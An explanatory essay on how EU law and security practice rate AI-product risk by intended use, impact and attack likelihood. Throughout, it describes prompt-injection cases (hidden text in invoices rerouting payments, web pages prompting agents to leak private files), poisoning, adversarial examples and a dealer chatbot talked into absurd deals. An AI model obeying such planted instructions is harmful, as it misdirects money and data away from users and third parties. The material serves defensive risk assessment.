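# Risk-based security requirements for AI products: attack likelihood, impact and intended use

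## What a risk-based security requirement is

A risk-based security requirement is a rule about protecting a product from attack, and its content or strictness depends on how much risk the product carries. Risk here combines estimates of how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. Computer-security specialists and product-safety regulators have used these estimates for decades, and two recent European Union laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, apply them to products that contain artificial intelligence. An AI product is any good, program or service supplied for use in which a trained model does part of the work. The model alone is a component, like the engine of a car. The provider is whoever develops the product and supplies it under their own name.

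Suppose that two companies license the same language model. One sells a recipe app that turns a web page the user pastes in into a shopping list. The other sells accounts departments an assistant that reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and schedules the payments. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an invoice, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to swap one detail for another. In the recipe app, the worst plausible result is a wrong shopping list. In the invoice assistant, the same trick can replace a supplier's bank account number with the attacker's, so that the attacker receives the payment. The model has the same weakness in both products, and the trick may well work equally often. But few attackers would bother with the recipe app, and an attack on it would do far less damage.

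Suppose a regulator writes one list of controls for both products. A strict list might require a person to approve every output, the provider to log everything the model reads, and outside testers to try to break in once a year. The recipe app would then cost more to run than anyone will pay for it, and the log would become a new store of personal data to protect. A list light enough for the recipe app, such as encrypted connections and timely updates, would leave out a human check whenever a supplier's bank details change, which is probably the most important control for the invoice product. A compromise between the two lists would still burden the recipe app and leave the invoice product under-protected.

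Khlaaf (2023) made the general version of this argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits. She argued that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications, each with its own risks, to be assessed in the abstract. She called for a separate assessment of each intended use (roughly, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, documentation and sales material). She compared this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular airworthiness rules rather than trying to certify vehicles in general.

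### Attacks, accidents and the words for them

Security engineers describe such cases with a few terms. An asset is anything worth protecting. The invoice assistant's assets include the customer's money, the suppliers' bank details and the record of who approved what. A threat is a possible cause of harm to an asset, such as a fraudster who has learned that the office uses AI to read its post. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. Here, the model can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from instructions that happen to be in a document. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability, such as sending a poisoned invoice. An incident is an event that actually compromises data or a service, whether or not an attack caused it. A fire in the server room is therefore an incident, but a poisoned invoice that a filter catches is only an attack.

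The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), reprinted in full at cyberresilienceact.eu, grades vulnerabilities further. A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", and "actively exploited" once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has done so without the system owner's permission. The hidden-text weakness could pass through all three grades. If a researcher shows it in the bare model, it is a possible vulnerability of any product that uses the model. If it also works in the invoice assistant as customers run it, it is exploitable there. Once there is reliable evidence that a thief has used it to get an invoice paid, it is actively exploited, and the provider has a legal deadline to report it.

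Failure statistics are less useful for predicting deliberate attacks than for predicting random failures. Engineers can measure and publish the rates at which electromechanical parts break down. Software does not wear out. Khlaaf explains that its failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and recur until somebody changes the design. One of her examples is a program in which two threads wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Such a failure can look random from outside because the conditions for it arise by chance in ordinary use. An attacker can create those conditions deliberately. If an image classifier mislabels one ordinary photograph in ten thousand, that rate helps predict errors in daily service but is nearly useless against an attacker who searches for such photographs and submits only those.

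Khlaaf also distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. She thinks AI developers have applied security methods to safety problems, and her criticism is reasonable for a chatbot that produces biased text when nobody is attacking it. The distinction is harder to maintain for products that act on the world. Hidden text in an invoice is an attack on the assistant, but a supplier who has never used the product may bear the loss. Khlaaf's scheme can cover such cases because it classes a threat as one kind of hazard, a condition that can lead to harm.

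Attacks on AI products come in four main kinds. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered to make the model err, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it. In an extraction attack, someone questions a model at length to recover private training data or to collect enough answers to build a copy of the model. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. Poisoning often happens at another company before the product exists, so a provider who licenses a model can receive one that is already poisoned.

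### Baseline requirements and risk-based ones

A baseline requirement applies to every product of a kind, whatever its assessed risk. For example, Britain has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer devices since April 2024. The ban applies equally to makers of smart lamps and baby monitors, and an inspector can check compliance by examining the device. Baselines suit weaknesses that are cheap to fix and harmful in nearly every product. They also let inspectors avoid disputes about risk estimates.

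Risk-based requirements invite that argument because the provider both pays for the controls and estimates how much control the product needs, so it is tempted to estimate low. In return, the rule-maker can write a single rule that fits different products. The rule can require a human check on changed bank details for the invoice assistant, and nothing similar for the recipe app, without mentioning invoices or recipes.

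Most real regimes mix the two. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has a common list of requirements, but how they apply depends on each product's risks. The law firm DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe them as "uniform baseline requirements". The law's first annex, in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, opens with a duty to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". It then lists thirteen more specific properties, including secure default settings, access control, encryption, logging and a limited attack surface (the set of points where an attacker can get at the product). A product must have these properties "where applicable", based on its risk assessment. Under Article 13, the provider, whom the law calls the manufacturer, must record whether and how each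 property applies and justify in the technical documentation any requirement that does not.

The annex's second part, on handling vulnerabilities, reads much more like a baseline. Every manufacturer must list the product's software components, test its security regularly, adopt a policy for receiving reports of flaws and give a contact address for them, whatever the risk assessment finds. Risk still matters for repairs, because manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay "in relation to the risks posed".

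### Where the formula comes from

The pairing of likelihood and impact is much older than either EU law. The best-known example in computer security is SP 800-30, a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for federal agencies in 2002. It treated risk as a function of the likelihood that a threat exploits a vulnerability and the resulting impact on the organisation. NIST kept both factors when it rewrote the guide in 2012. ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard on managing information-security risk, has taken much the same approach since its first edition in 2008.

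Both documents address an organisation that runs computer systems and wants to know how much an attack would harm it. But when a company sells a product, much of the harm falls on other people. Product-safety law has always covered that kind of harm. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 defined risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury or damage to health, and the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 uses a close variant of that definition. The CRA combines the security guides' method with product-safety law's concern for harm to others. It requires manufacturers to minimise the impact of incidents, "including in relation to the health and safety of users".

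Khlaaf rates the severity and likelihood of a language-model hazard in an example derived from earlier work that adapted a US military standard for system safety. The hazard, which involves no attacker, is text that encodes bias and so harms some groups disproportionately. She rates its severity "critical", because the text could contribute to physical or mental injury to several people, and its likelihood "occasional", meaning above one in a thousand and below one in ten. That range spans a factor of a hundred, so the likelihood rating is imprecise. Khlaaf also warns that assessors cannot quantify the failures of machine-learning models as they can those of industrial control systems.

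### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a product-security law that has been in force since December 2024. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. It defines cybersecurity risk as the loss or disruption that an incident could cause, measured by combining "the magnitude of such loss or disruption" with the likelihood of the incident. The law firm CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* lists smart doorbells, connected toys, password managers and operating systems among the products covered. The CRA excludes road vehicles, certified aviation equipment and medical devices such as pacemakers, because other EU laws govern them, but it covers an ordinary laptop used on a hospital ward.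 It also excludes software that a company writes for its own use and never puts on the market.

It is harder to tell whether the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers AI products, because so many of them run on somebody else's servers. The European Commission addressed remote software in guidance it announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (2026). The guidance does not bind courts, but market authorities will look to it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the user must download, install or otherwise receive the software and be able to operate it on their own side. Software that a provider runs remotely for its users "regularly falls outside the scope", because the CRA's duties apply to putting a product on the market and EU law treats remotely run software as a service. Directive 2022/2555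 (known as NIS2) deals with cloud services, and it covers providers of medium size and above, according to the passage of the CRA's preamble reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 12*.

The one large exception is that remote processing can count as part of an installed product that depends on it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* sets out the Commission's three questions: whether the processing happens at a distance, whether the product would lose one of its functions without it, and whether the manufacturer designed and developed the remote software or had responsibility for it. A chatbot that people use only in a browser is outside the CRA. If the same chatbot is offered in a phone app, the CRA covers both the app and the provider's own servers that run the model, because the app cannot answer without them. If the provider instead rents another company's model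 over the internet, the answer to the third question is probably no, in which case the CRA covers the app but not the model. It is less clear how much fine-tuning of a rented model would make the app's provider responsible for it.

### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act classifies AI systems by use, largely regardless of whether people download them or use them through a browser. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. Nine practices, including social scoring, count as unacceptable and are illegal or soon will be. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on credit and controlling safety components in critical infrastructure. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency requirements, and the Act sets no rules for systems with minimal or no risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and grades them by capability.

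Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", nearly word for word the definition that international standards bodies use for safety standards. Whereas the CRA ties risk to an incident, the AI Act ties it to harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, with no incident required. A hiring tool that marks down women is therefore a risk under the Act even if nobody attacks it. Article 15 covers security, requiring high-risk systems to withstand attack and listing data poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Prompt injection is not on the list, though "model flaws" is broad enough to include it.

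The recipe app falls under the CRA because it is installed on a phone. The invoice assistant does not if customers open it in a browser, and paying invoices is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses either. The assistant therefore has fewer product-security duties than the lower-risk recipe app, even though it could lose someone a great deal of money. NIS2 may still bind its provider as a cloud company, and shipping the assistant as a browser extension would bring it under the CRA. The scope of both laws depends on how a product reaches its users and what field it serves, and the assessed risk of the individual product matters only within that scope.

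### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July, postponed them. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

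| Date | Law | What begins to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | CRA | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools |
| 11 December 2027 | CRA | Remaining duties, including the risk assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

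The reporting duty already applies, and it is a baseline requirement because the maker of a recipe app has the same deadlines as the maker of a firewall. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives these deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available; for a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

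## Intended use and the harm an attack can do in it

The recipe app and the invoice assistant use the same model but carry different risks because people use them for different things. An assessor therefore has to establish what a product is for before rating any attack on it, and EU law provides three definitions for doing so.

### Intended purpose, foreseeable use and foreseeable misuse

A product's intended purpose is the use its manufacturer specifies, including the context and conditions of that use. Under Article 3 of the CRA (text at cyberresilienceact.eu), an assessor finds it in the instructions, the technical documentation and any "promotional or sales materials and statements". The AI Act defines the term in almost the same words. The developers' unstated intentions don't count. Suppose the invoice assistant's engineers write a manual for a tool that drafts payments, but the sales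 team promises customers software that pays the bills overnight. Unattended payment is then part of the intended purpose.

Reasonably foreseeable use is wider than the intended purpose because it includes uses that the manufacturer did not necessarily specify but that are "likely to result" from foreseeable human behaviour or from technical operations or interactions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the intended purpose but "may result" from foreseeable behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

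The recipe app shows how these differ. Its provider advertises shopping lists and never mentions allergies, but some users will still paste in a nut-free recipe and trust the list to stay nut-free. This foreseeable use changes the assessment, because an attacker who can swap one ingredient for another can put someone in hospital. If the provider tells users in the instructions not to rely on the app for allergy diets, the same behaviour goes against the intended purpose and becomes foreseeable misuse. Few users will read that instruction, so the behaviour will be about as common as before. A forbidden use that many people make anyway seems to fit the definitions of both foreseeable use and foreseeable misuse.

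The manufacturer's duties depend on whether a behaviour counts as foreseeable use or foreseeable misuse. Article 6 of the CRA requires a product to be secure when people use it for its intended purpose "or under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". For foreseeable misuse, Annex II, also at cyberresilienceact.eu, requires the manufacturer to tell users about any circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. Roughly, the manufacturer must build for foreseeable use and warn about foreseeable misuse. Warning users costs less, so the manufacturer has a reason to classify awkward behaviour as misuse. The AI Act leaves less room for this because it has no category between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and its Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both.

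AI developers often use "misuse" to mean deliberate harm, such as asking a model to write malware. In law, the term mostly covers ordinary users ignoring the manual, for example by connecting a device meant for a secured factory network to a café's wifi. When an attacker hides text in a web page, the user is usually the victim.

### One classifier in three products

An assessor can work out from the intended use who can reach the product, which assets it touches and what a wrong output could cause. All of these can vary greatly between products that use the same technology. Suppose three companies license the same image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category. One company builds it into a photo-album app, another into a car that reads speed-limit signs, and the third into software that checks clinic scans for tumours. An attacker finds a way to alter pictures so that the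 classifier picks the wrong category, and it works equally well on all three products.

| | Photo album | Car | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply a picture | The owner, and anyone who sends the owner photographs | Anyone who can put a sticker on a road sign | Clinic staff, and other hospitals that send scans |
| What the product touches | Private photographs | The car's speed, and so the lives of people in and around it | Medical records and decisions about treatment |
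| What a wrong label leads to | A dog filed among the cats | The wrong speed, within a second or so | A missed tumour or a needless biopsy |

The car is the easiest to reach, although its camera has no connection to the internet, because the attacker needs no account, password or contact with the owner. An outsider would find it much harder to get an altered scan into the clinic, but the resulting error could go unnoticed for months, whereas a driver may see at once that the car has misread a sign. An attacker gains nothing from wrong labels in the album. A flaw that lets a stranger copy the photographs would hurt the owner more than wrong labels would, so an assessor who tested only the classifier's labels would miss the product's main risk.

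"Clinic" is still too coarse a description, because the harm an attack can do also depends on how the clinic uses the classifier. If a radiologist reads every scan and the software gives a second opinion, the attack has to get past both. If the software sorts the queue so that the radiologist sees suspicious scans first, a wrong label delays a diagnosis. If the software clears scans that nobody else will look at, the wrong label goes straight into the patient's file. The CRA's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" largely for this reason. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) lists the operating environment, the assets that need protection and how long people will keep the product as things manufacturers should consider.

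The intended purpose also helps decide which law applies. The CRA covers the album app but not the car or the clinic software. Whether EU medical-device law applies depends on the purpose the maker states, so the same classifier can be part of a medical device at one company and part of an ordinary app at another.

### Rating the harm

Assessors usually rate impact on a scale of three to five levels, with a short description of each level so that two people rating the same attack reach similar answers. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard of 2021, has four levels, from negligible to severe, and engineers apply them separately to safety, money, operations and privacy. The AI Act adds harm to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. A simplified scale covering all five might look like this:

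| Kind of harm | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No injury | An injury that heals | Death or permanent injury |
| Money | A loss the victim barely notices | A loss the victim recovers from with effort | A loss the victim may never recover from |
| Operations | Annoyance | A day or more of lost work | An essential service stops |
| Privacy | Data that nobody can link to a person | Names and contact details | Health, financial or intimate data about named people |
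| Rights | A wrong decision that staff reverse on request | A wrong decision that takes an appeal to reverse | Loss of a job, a home or liberty before anyone corrects the error |

Setting the boundaries takes judgement, and a provider would have to adapt them to its product. The provider should also record whether the harm is reversible, since a bank can sometimes recall a payment but nobody can recall a leaked scan.

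An attack often does several kinds of harm at once, and averaging the ratings hides the worst of them. Suppose an assessor gives the sign-reading car a 3 for safety and a 1 for everything else. The average is 1.4, which rounds to "low" even though the attack can kill people. The assessor can avoid this by keeping the ratings separate, or by carrying only the highest one forward to the next step, where impact is combined with likelihood.

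The impact rating also depends on whose loss the scale measures. Most companies already have an impact scale for their own business risks, but reusing it can understate the harm to others. On a scale where anything under €100,000 counts as minor, a €40,000 payment that the invoice assistant sends to a thief is minor, even if it closes the two-person supplier that was waiting for the money. The supplier had no say in how its customer set up the assistant, just as the pedestrian did not choose the car's sign reader and the patient did not choose the clinic's software. The CRA's definition of risk does not restrict the loss to the manufacturer or even to the customer. ISO/SAE 21434 is more explicit and has engineers rate the harm to road users. The European Commission wrote in the March draft that a manufacturer's internal risk tolerance and commercial strategy are irrelevant to whether a product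 is secure enough, but both influence the assessment when a company rates impact by its own financial losses.

The number of people one attack can reach needs its own entry. If an attacker takes €200 from each of 50,000 users of a shopping assistant, no victim's loss rates above 1 or 2, yet the total is €10 million. Attacks on AI products can reach more people at almost no extra cost. For example, a hidden instruction on a popular web page can reach every user whose assistant summarises the page. Copies of a model also tend to fail in the same way, while human clerks and drivers make different mistakes. A sticker that fools one car will probably fool every car with the same software.

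EU law takes account of reach mainly by product category. Under Article 7 of the CRA, a category can qualify as "important", and so face stricter checks before sale, if its function could disrupt or damage "a large number of other products" or harm its users' health, security or safety. Article 8 provides for a "critical" class, partly based on whether incidents could seriously disrupt supply chains across the EU. These categories are too broad to replace a count for each product, since a shopping assistant with a million users belongs to the same category as one with a hundred.

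### An agent's permissions set its worst case

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, and carries them out through tools. Its permissions are the actions that the surrounding software lets it take. When a prompt injection succeeds, the attacker can use those permissions through the agent. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its authority, which the attacker lacks, on the attacker's behalf.

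An assessor can find the worst case by listing what the agent is able to do, without predicting what it will do. If an invoice assistant only drafts payments for an accountant to approve, an attacker can at worst put a convincing false draft in front of a tired accountant. If the assistant can pay suppliers whose bank details are already on file, the attacker can trigger wrong or duplicate payments, but the office can ask the suppliers for the money back, unless the attacker is one of them. If the assistant can also change bank details, the attacker can send payments to their own account. With access to the office mailbox as well, the attacker can read contracts and send poisoned invoices to other companies from a genuine address.

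The amount an attacker can take depends on the limit per payment, the number of payments the assistant can make, and how often the office checks its accounts. With a limit of €5,000 per payment, 20 payments a day and a check every five working days, an attacker can take €500,000 before anyone looks. A cap of €10,000 on each day's total reduces that to €50,000.

A limit lowers the worst case only if ordinary code outside the model enforces it. Providers often write limits into the model's instructions instead, for example by telling it never to pay more than €5,000, but sometimes the model follows the attacker's text instead. The instruction may well make successful attacks rarer, but the largest possible loss stays the same.

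Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If an agent can read a user's private files, read strangers' web pages and send messages, a stranger can plant instructions in a web page that get the agent to find the files and send them out. The programmer Simon Willison has warned about this combination. Removing any one of the permissions prevents this theft, because the agent would then have no private files to leak, no exposure to the stranger's instructions, or no way to send the files. Assessors therefore need to evaluate the permissions as a set, not approve each one separately.

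The worst case is a crude estimate because it leaves out safeguards such as the bank's fraud checks or a supplier calling about a late payment. It is still useful for comparing designs, because engineers can work it out from the configuration without knowing how often injections succeed. It is much less useful for an agent that works in the user's own browser with the user's accounts logged in. The worst case there is roughly everything the user can do online, whatever the agent is for, so the rating is always "high". For such an agent, the provider does better to reduce the permissions first, perhaps by giving the agent a separate browser profile with no bank login, and then rate the worst case that remains.

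### Why intended use matters to an attacker who ignores it

Attackers can use a product in ways its maker didn't intend, which seems to count against basing a security assessment on intended use. In 2016 the operators of Mirai, malicious software that spread through factory-set passwords, took over huge numbers of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers and used them to flood other computers with traffic. That October, one such flood hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix. The makers had sold the cameras for watching a driveway or a shop till. Anyone who assessed a camera for that use alone would have thought the worst outcome was a lost recording or a stranger watching the driveway.

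Even here, intended use was informative. It affects what attackers can reach and what they gain, though it never limits their methods. Owners wanted to watch the driveway from their phones, so the camera had to be a small computer with a permanent internet connection, which could send traffic to anyone. An assessor who listed everything the camera could do under somebody else's control, rather than only the ways it could fail at its job, would have had a good chance of finding the Mirai scenario. An assessor can also infer something about the attackers from the intended use, since state-backed groups have more interest in a power station's VPN than in a household's.

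The objection has more force against AI products that run on general models. A thermostat can do little besides control the heating, but a shop's chatbot for delivery questions usually runs on a model that can also write code, draft letters and argue about politics. Stating a narrow use doesn't remove those abilities. In December 2023, visitors to a Chevrolet dealer's website in California got its chatbot to write Python programs and to agree to sell a car for a dollar. Such abilities add less to the impact of an attack if the attacker could get them elsewhere. When a car dealer's chatbot writes free code, the dealer pays some computing fees and suffers some embarrassment. The harm would be much greater if the chatbot could look up customers' finance agreements, or if it placed an order whenever it agreed to a sale.

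For a narrow AI product, the assessor should identify the exposure and the assets from its intended use, then assume that an attacker can make the model do anything it is capable of with those assets. This assumption is pessimistic, but it seems fair as long as developers can't reliably stop models from following hidden instructions. If the product ships with the model's weights on the device, the weights are also an asset, and developers can set the level of protection according to the strength of the attackers they expect.

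### Assistants with no single use

Providers of general-purpose assistants cannot easily specify a single intended use. One person may use the assistant to write a birthday poem, a nurse to check a dose and a manager to rank job applicants. Exposure, assets and the consequences of an error differ in each case, and the provider may not know which case applies.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose a rule for deciding which systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting it or excluding high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough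 if the provider's examples and general presentation promote it. Any limits have to appear clearly and coherently in all the materials.

DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it "may set a high bar". That seems right, given how many providers advertise their assistants as able to help with any task. The guidelines are not binding, and the text could still change. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

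Classification only determines which rules apply, so someone still has to estimate the risk. One option is to assess each deployment separately, as Khlaaf recommends for general-purpose models. For example, a hospital that connects an assistant to its patient records can say who will use it, what it can read and who checks its answers. The AI Act also moves some responsibility towards those who deploy the system. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations.

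This works well for business customers who build a product with a specific use. But the hospital can't inspect the model's training data or repair the model, so it depends on the provider for half of what it needs to know. When a member of the public asks the assistant about chest pain, there is no deploying organisation, so only the provider can assess the risk.

The provider could instead secure the whole product for the worst foreseeable use. It then needs no information about individual users and can't understate the risk by choosing a low-risk example. But somebody could foresee almost any use of a general assistant, so a request for a poem would get the same controls as a question about a dose. This repeats the problem of applying a strict list written for the invoice assistant to the recipe app. The CRA's word "likely" helps a little, because the provider can leave out uses that it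 can imagine but has no reason to expect.

The worst-use assumption works better when applied to one function at a time. A plain chat that returns text to one person has no payments to divert, though its answers can still mislead. Web browsing exposes the product to text written by strangers. File storage and long-term memory give an attacker something to steal, and connections to email or a bank let the attacker act. The provider can assume the worst foreseeable use of each function it ships, check for dangerous combinations, and require strong controls only for the functions and combinations that need them. The poem writer never turns on the bank connection, so its controls don't affect them. Business customers then assess what they add, such as the patient records.

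That division of work looks more practical than either of the pure approaches, but it leaves a gap because bad advice can do harm without any special function. If an attacker gets false medical information into the pages an assistant reads, the harm comes through plain text, and its severity depends on what the reader does next. For that risk, the provider has to go back to asking how people use the product, or restrict what they can use it for.

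### When narrowing the use is a real measure

Narrowing a product's use can lower the risk or merely change who gets the blame. In its March draft on the CRA, the European Commission accepted narrowing as a legitimate measure. It listed defining the intended purpose and the reasonably foreseeable use "more precisely" alongside technical safeguards and reduced functionality. Including foreseeable use is odd, because the manufacturer specifies the intended purpose but can only find out what people will foreseeably do, or change the product so that they do something else.

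The Commission also wrote that the CRA "does not provide for the transfer of cybersecurity risk or responsibility to ...". Instructions can support secure operation, for instance when the manufacturer has restricted the product to trusted environments and tells users what risks remain, but they can't make up for poor design. According to Orrick's summary of the final guidance, a manufacturer that cannot adequately address a risk with the measures available may have to change the product's design, functionality or intended purpose. Cost does not justify leaving the risk unaddressed.

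In *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), the security firm SCHUTZWERK reads the final text as allowing a protected environment to form part of a product's intended purpose if the environment is real, the manufacturer has documented it, and the product and its documentation support secure operation there. A vague disclaimer that leaves the customer with an unsolved design problem does not count. In the firm's example of an app that controls equipment, the note "operate in trusted networks only" can't replace a login on the control interface, but it can accompany one as a stated assumption if the manufacturer has assessed the remaining risk.

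DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for Europe's technology companies, wanted more than this. In its *Feedback on CRA risk assessment guidance* (2025), it asked the Commission to say that a product's stated purpose takes precedence over uses that are foreseeable but prohibited. Its example is a device for a secured internal network. The association argued that the risk on such a network may be low enough for the manufacturer to leave out encryption, and that the manufacturer should not have to design for customers who plug the device into an unsecured network anyway. DIGITALEUROPE also objected to treating a product as professional only if non-professionals cannot use it. It wanted the classification to be based on the documentation, and it pointed out that selling only to professionals could raise antitrust concerns.

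Manufacturers can reasonably complain that if they can never rely on stated conditions, they have to build every factory sensor for the open internet, and factories pay for protection they already have. But if a prohibition always took priority, a manufacturer could remove any foreseeable use from its assessment by forbidding it, and could exclude the allergy problem in the recipe app with one line of text. In the passage on remaining risk in its March draft, the Commission measures a product against the intended purpose and the foreseeable use together, and does not adopt the ranking. For the factory sensor, much depends on whether misconnection is common. A trained engineer who installs ten sensors from a wiring plan probably won't put them on the guest wifi, but if the same sensor sells well in hardware shops, somebody will make that mistake.

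A restriction therefore counts as a security measure to the extent that it changes who can reach the product, what the product has access to or what follows from an error. The provider of the invoice assistant might restrict it to invoices from registered suppliers. If the software discards all other mail before the model reads it, a stranger can no longer get a poisoned invoice to the model, and the assessor can lower the exposure, although a criminal who breaks into a supplier's mailbox can still get one through. If the provider only writes that customers must check all changes of bank details themselves, while advertising payment without human effort, it has prepared a defence against customer complaints but has changed nothing about the attack.

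Design can also make people keep to a restriction without blocking anything. For example, a maker may limit its clinic software to second opinions. If the screen shows the software's finding only after the radiologist has entered one, the radiologist has to look at the scan first, and the limit will mostly hold. If the finding appears as soon as the scan opens, the maker should expect busy radiologists to start relying on it, especially if its salespeople promise the hospital savings on radiologists.

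Providers of general-purpose assistants can tell whether a restriction works more easily than most manufacturers can, because the conversations run through their own servers. For example, after telling users not to ask about medical doses, a provider can estimate, within the limits of privacy law, how many conversations still concern them. If the share is one in a thousand, the restriction may be having some effect, but if it is one in ten, medical advice is a foreseeable use of that assistant.

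## What the likelihood of a deliberate attack means

The likelihood of an attack is the chance that somebody attempts it and succeeds within a stated period. An assessor can estimate the chance of an attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds separately, then multiply them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fraudster will send the invoice assistant one poisoned invoice this year, and a 10% chance that the assistant pays it. The likelihood of a fraudulent payment is then 5% for the year. Hidden text might also have a 10% chance of fooling the recipe app, but if there is only a 0.1% chance that anyone tries, the likelihood is 0.01%.

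Estimating the chance that someone attempts an attack requires different evidence from estimating the chance that it succeeds. Engineers can estimate the chance of success by attacking their own product, but they cannot test how many criminals will target it, because that depends on what there is to steal and how many easier targets are available. Security measures also affect the two chances differently. A filter for hidden text makes success less likely, while a low cap on payments leaves the chance of success unchanged but may lead a fraudster to choose another target.

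The CRA defines risk by the likelihood of an incident, so an attempted attack that the filter stops doesn't count towards that likelihood. The provider should still record these attempts, because they are usually its best evidence of how often people try to attack the product.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers rarely try only once, and software lets them try again at almost no cost. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with a chance of 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one succeeds, so the chance of at least one success is

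1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success and an attacker makes n = 100 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% after about 300. To keep it below 10% over 100 attempts, the provider would have to reduce p to about 0.1%.

If each of 100 attempts has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is one. That figure applies when losses add up, as they do when each poisoned invoice costs somebody a payment. When a single success does all the damage, for example by leaking the customer list, the right figure is the 63% chance of at least one success.

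Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose hidden text always works on the 1% of customers who have switched off a filter and never works on the rest. An attacker who sends one invoice to each of 100 randomly chosen customers has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the attacker sends all 100 invoices to one randomly chosen customer, the chance is only 1%, because the other 99 attempts will have the same result as the first. The average success rate per invoice is 1% in both cases.

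Attackers also learn from failure. If p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failed attempt, the chance of success within ten attempts is about 43%, compared with just under 10% if p stays constant. The provider can also respond to failed attempts. If it blocks an account after ten failures, n cannot exceed 10 for that account, although the attacker may open another one. An assessor who uses the formula therefore needs to record what counts as an attempt and what the attempts have in common, such as an account, a customer or a version of the model.

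### Attackers who choose and adapt

US agencies have ranked terrorist threats to infrastructure by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, so their product is the likelihood defined above. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued that this formula can mislead the people who use it to allocate defences.

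One of his objections is that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations between the factors. Suppose the invoice assistant has 100 customers, and an attack succeeds half the time against the ten with weak settings and 1% of the time against the other 90. The average success rate is 5.9%, so ten attacks on customers picked at random would produce 0.59 successes on average. If the attackers can tell which customers are weak, ten attacks would produce an average of five.

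Cox also objected to assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents. He wanted analysts to model how those opponents pursue their goals as they learn. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) develops this argument through simple invented examples. In one, a defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, for which the defender may have prepared, and the bottom two, which may be too hard. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker knew it. In another, the attacker has no idea what will work and copies the defender's top choice, so any ranking would prove correct, even a random one.

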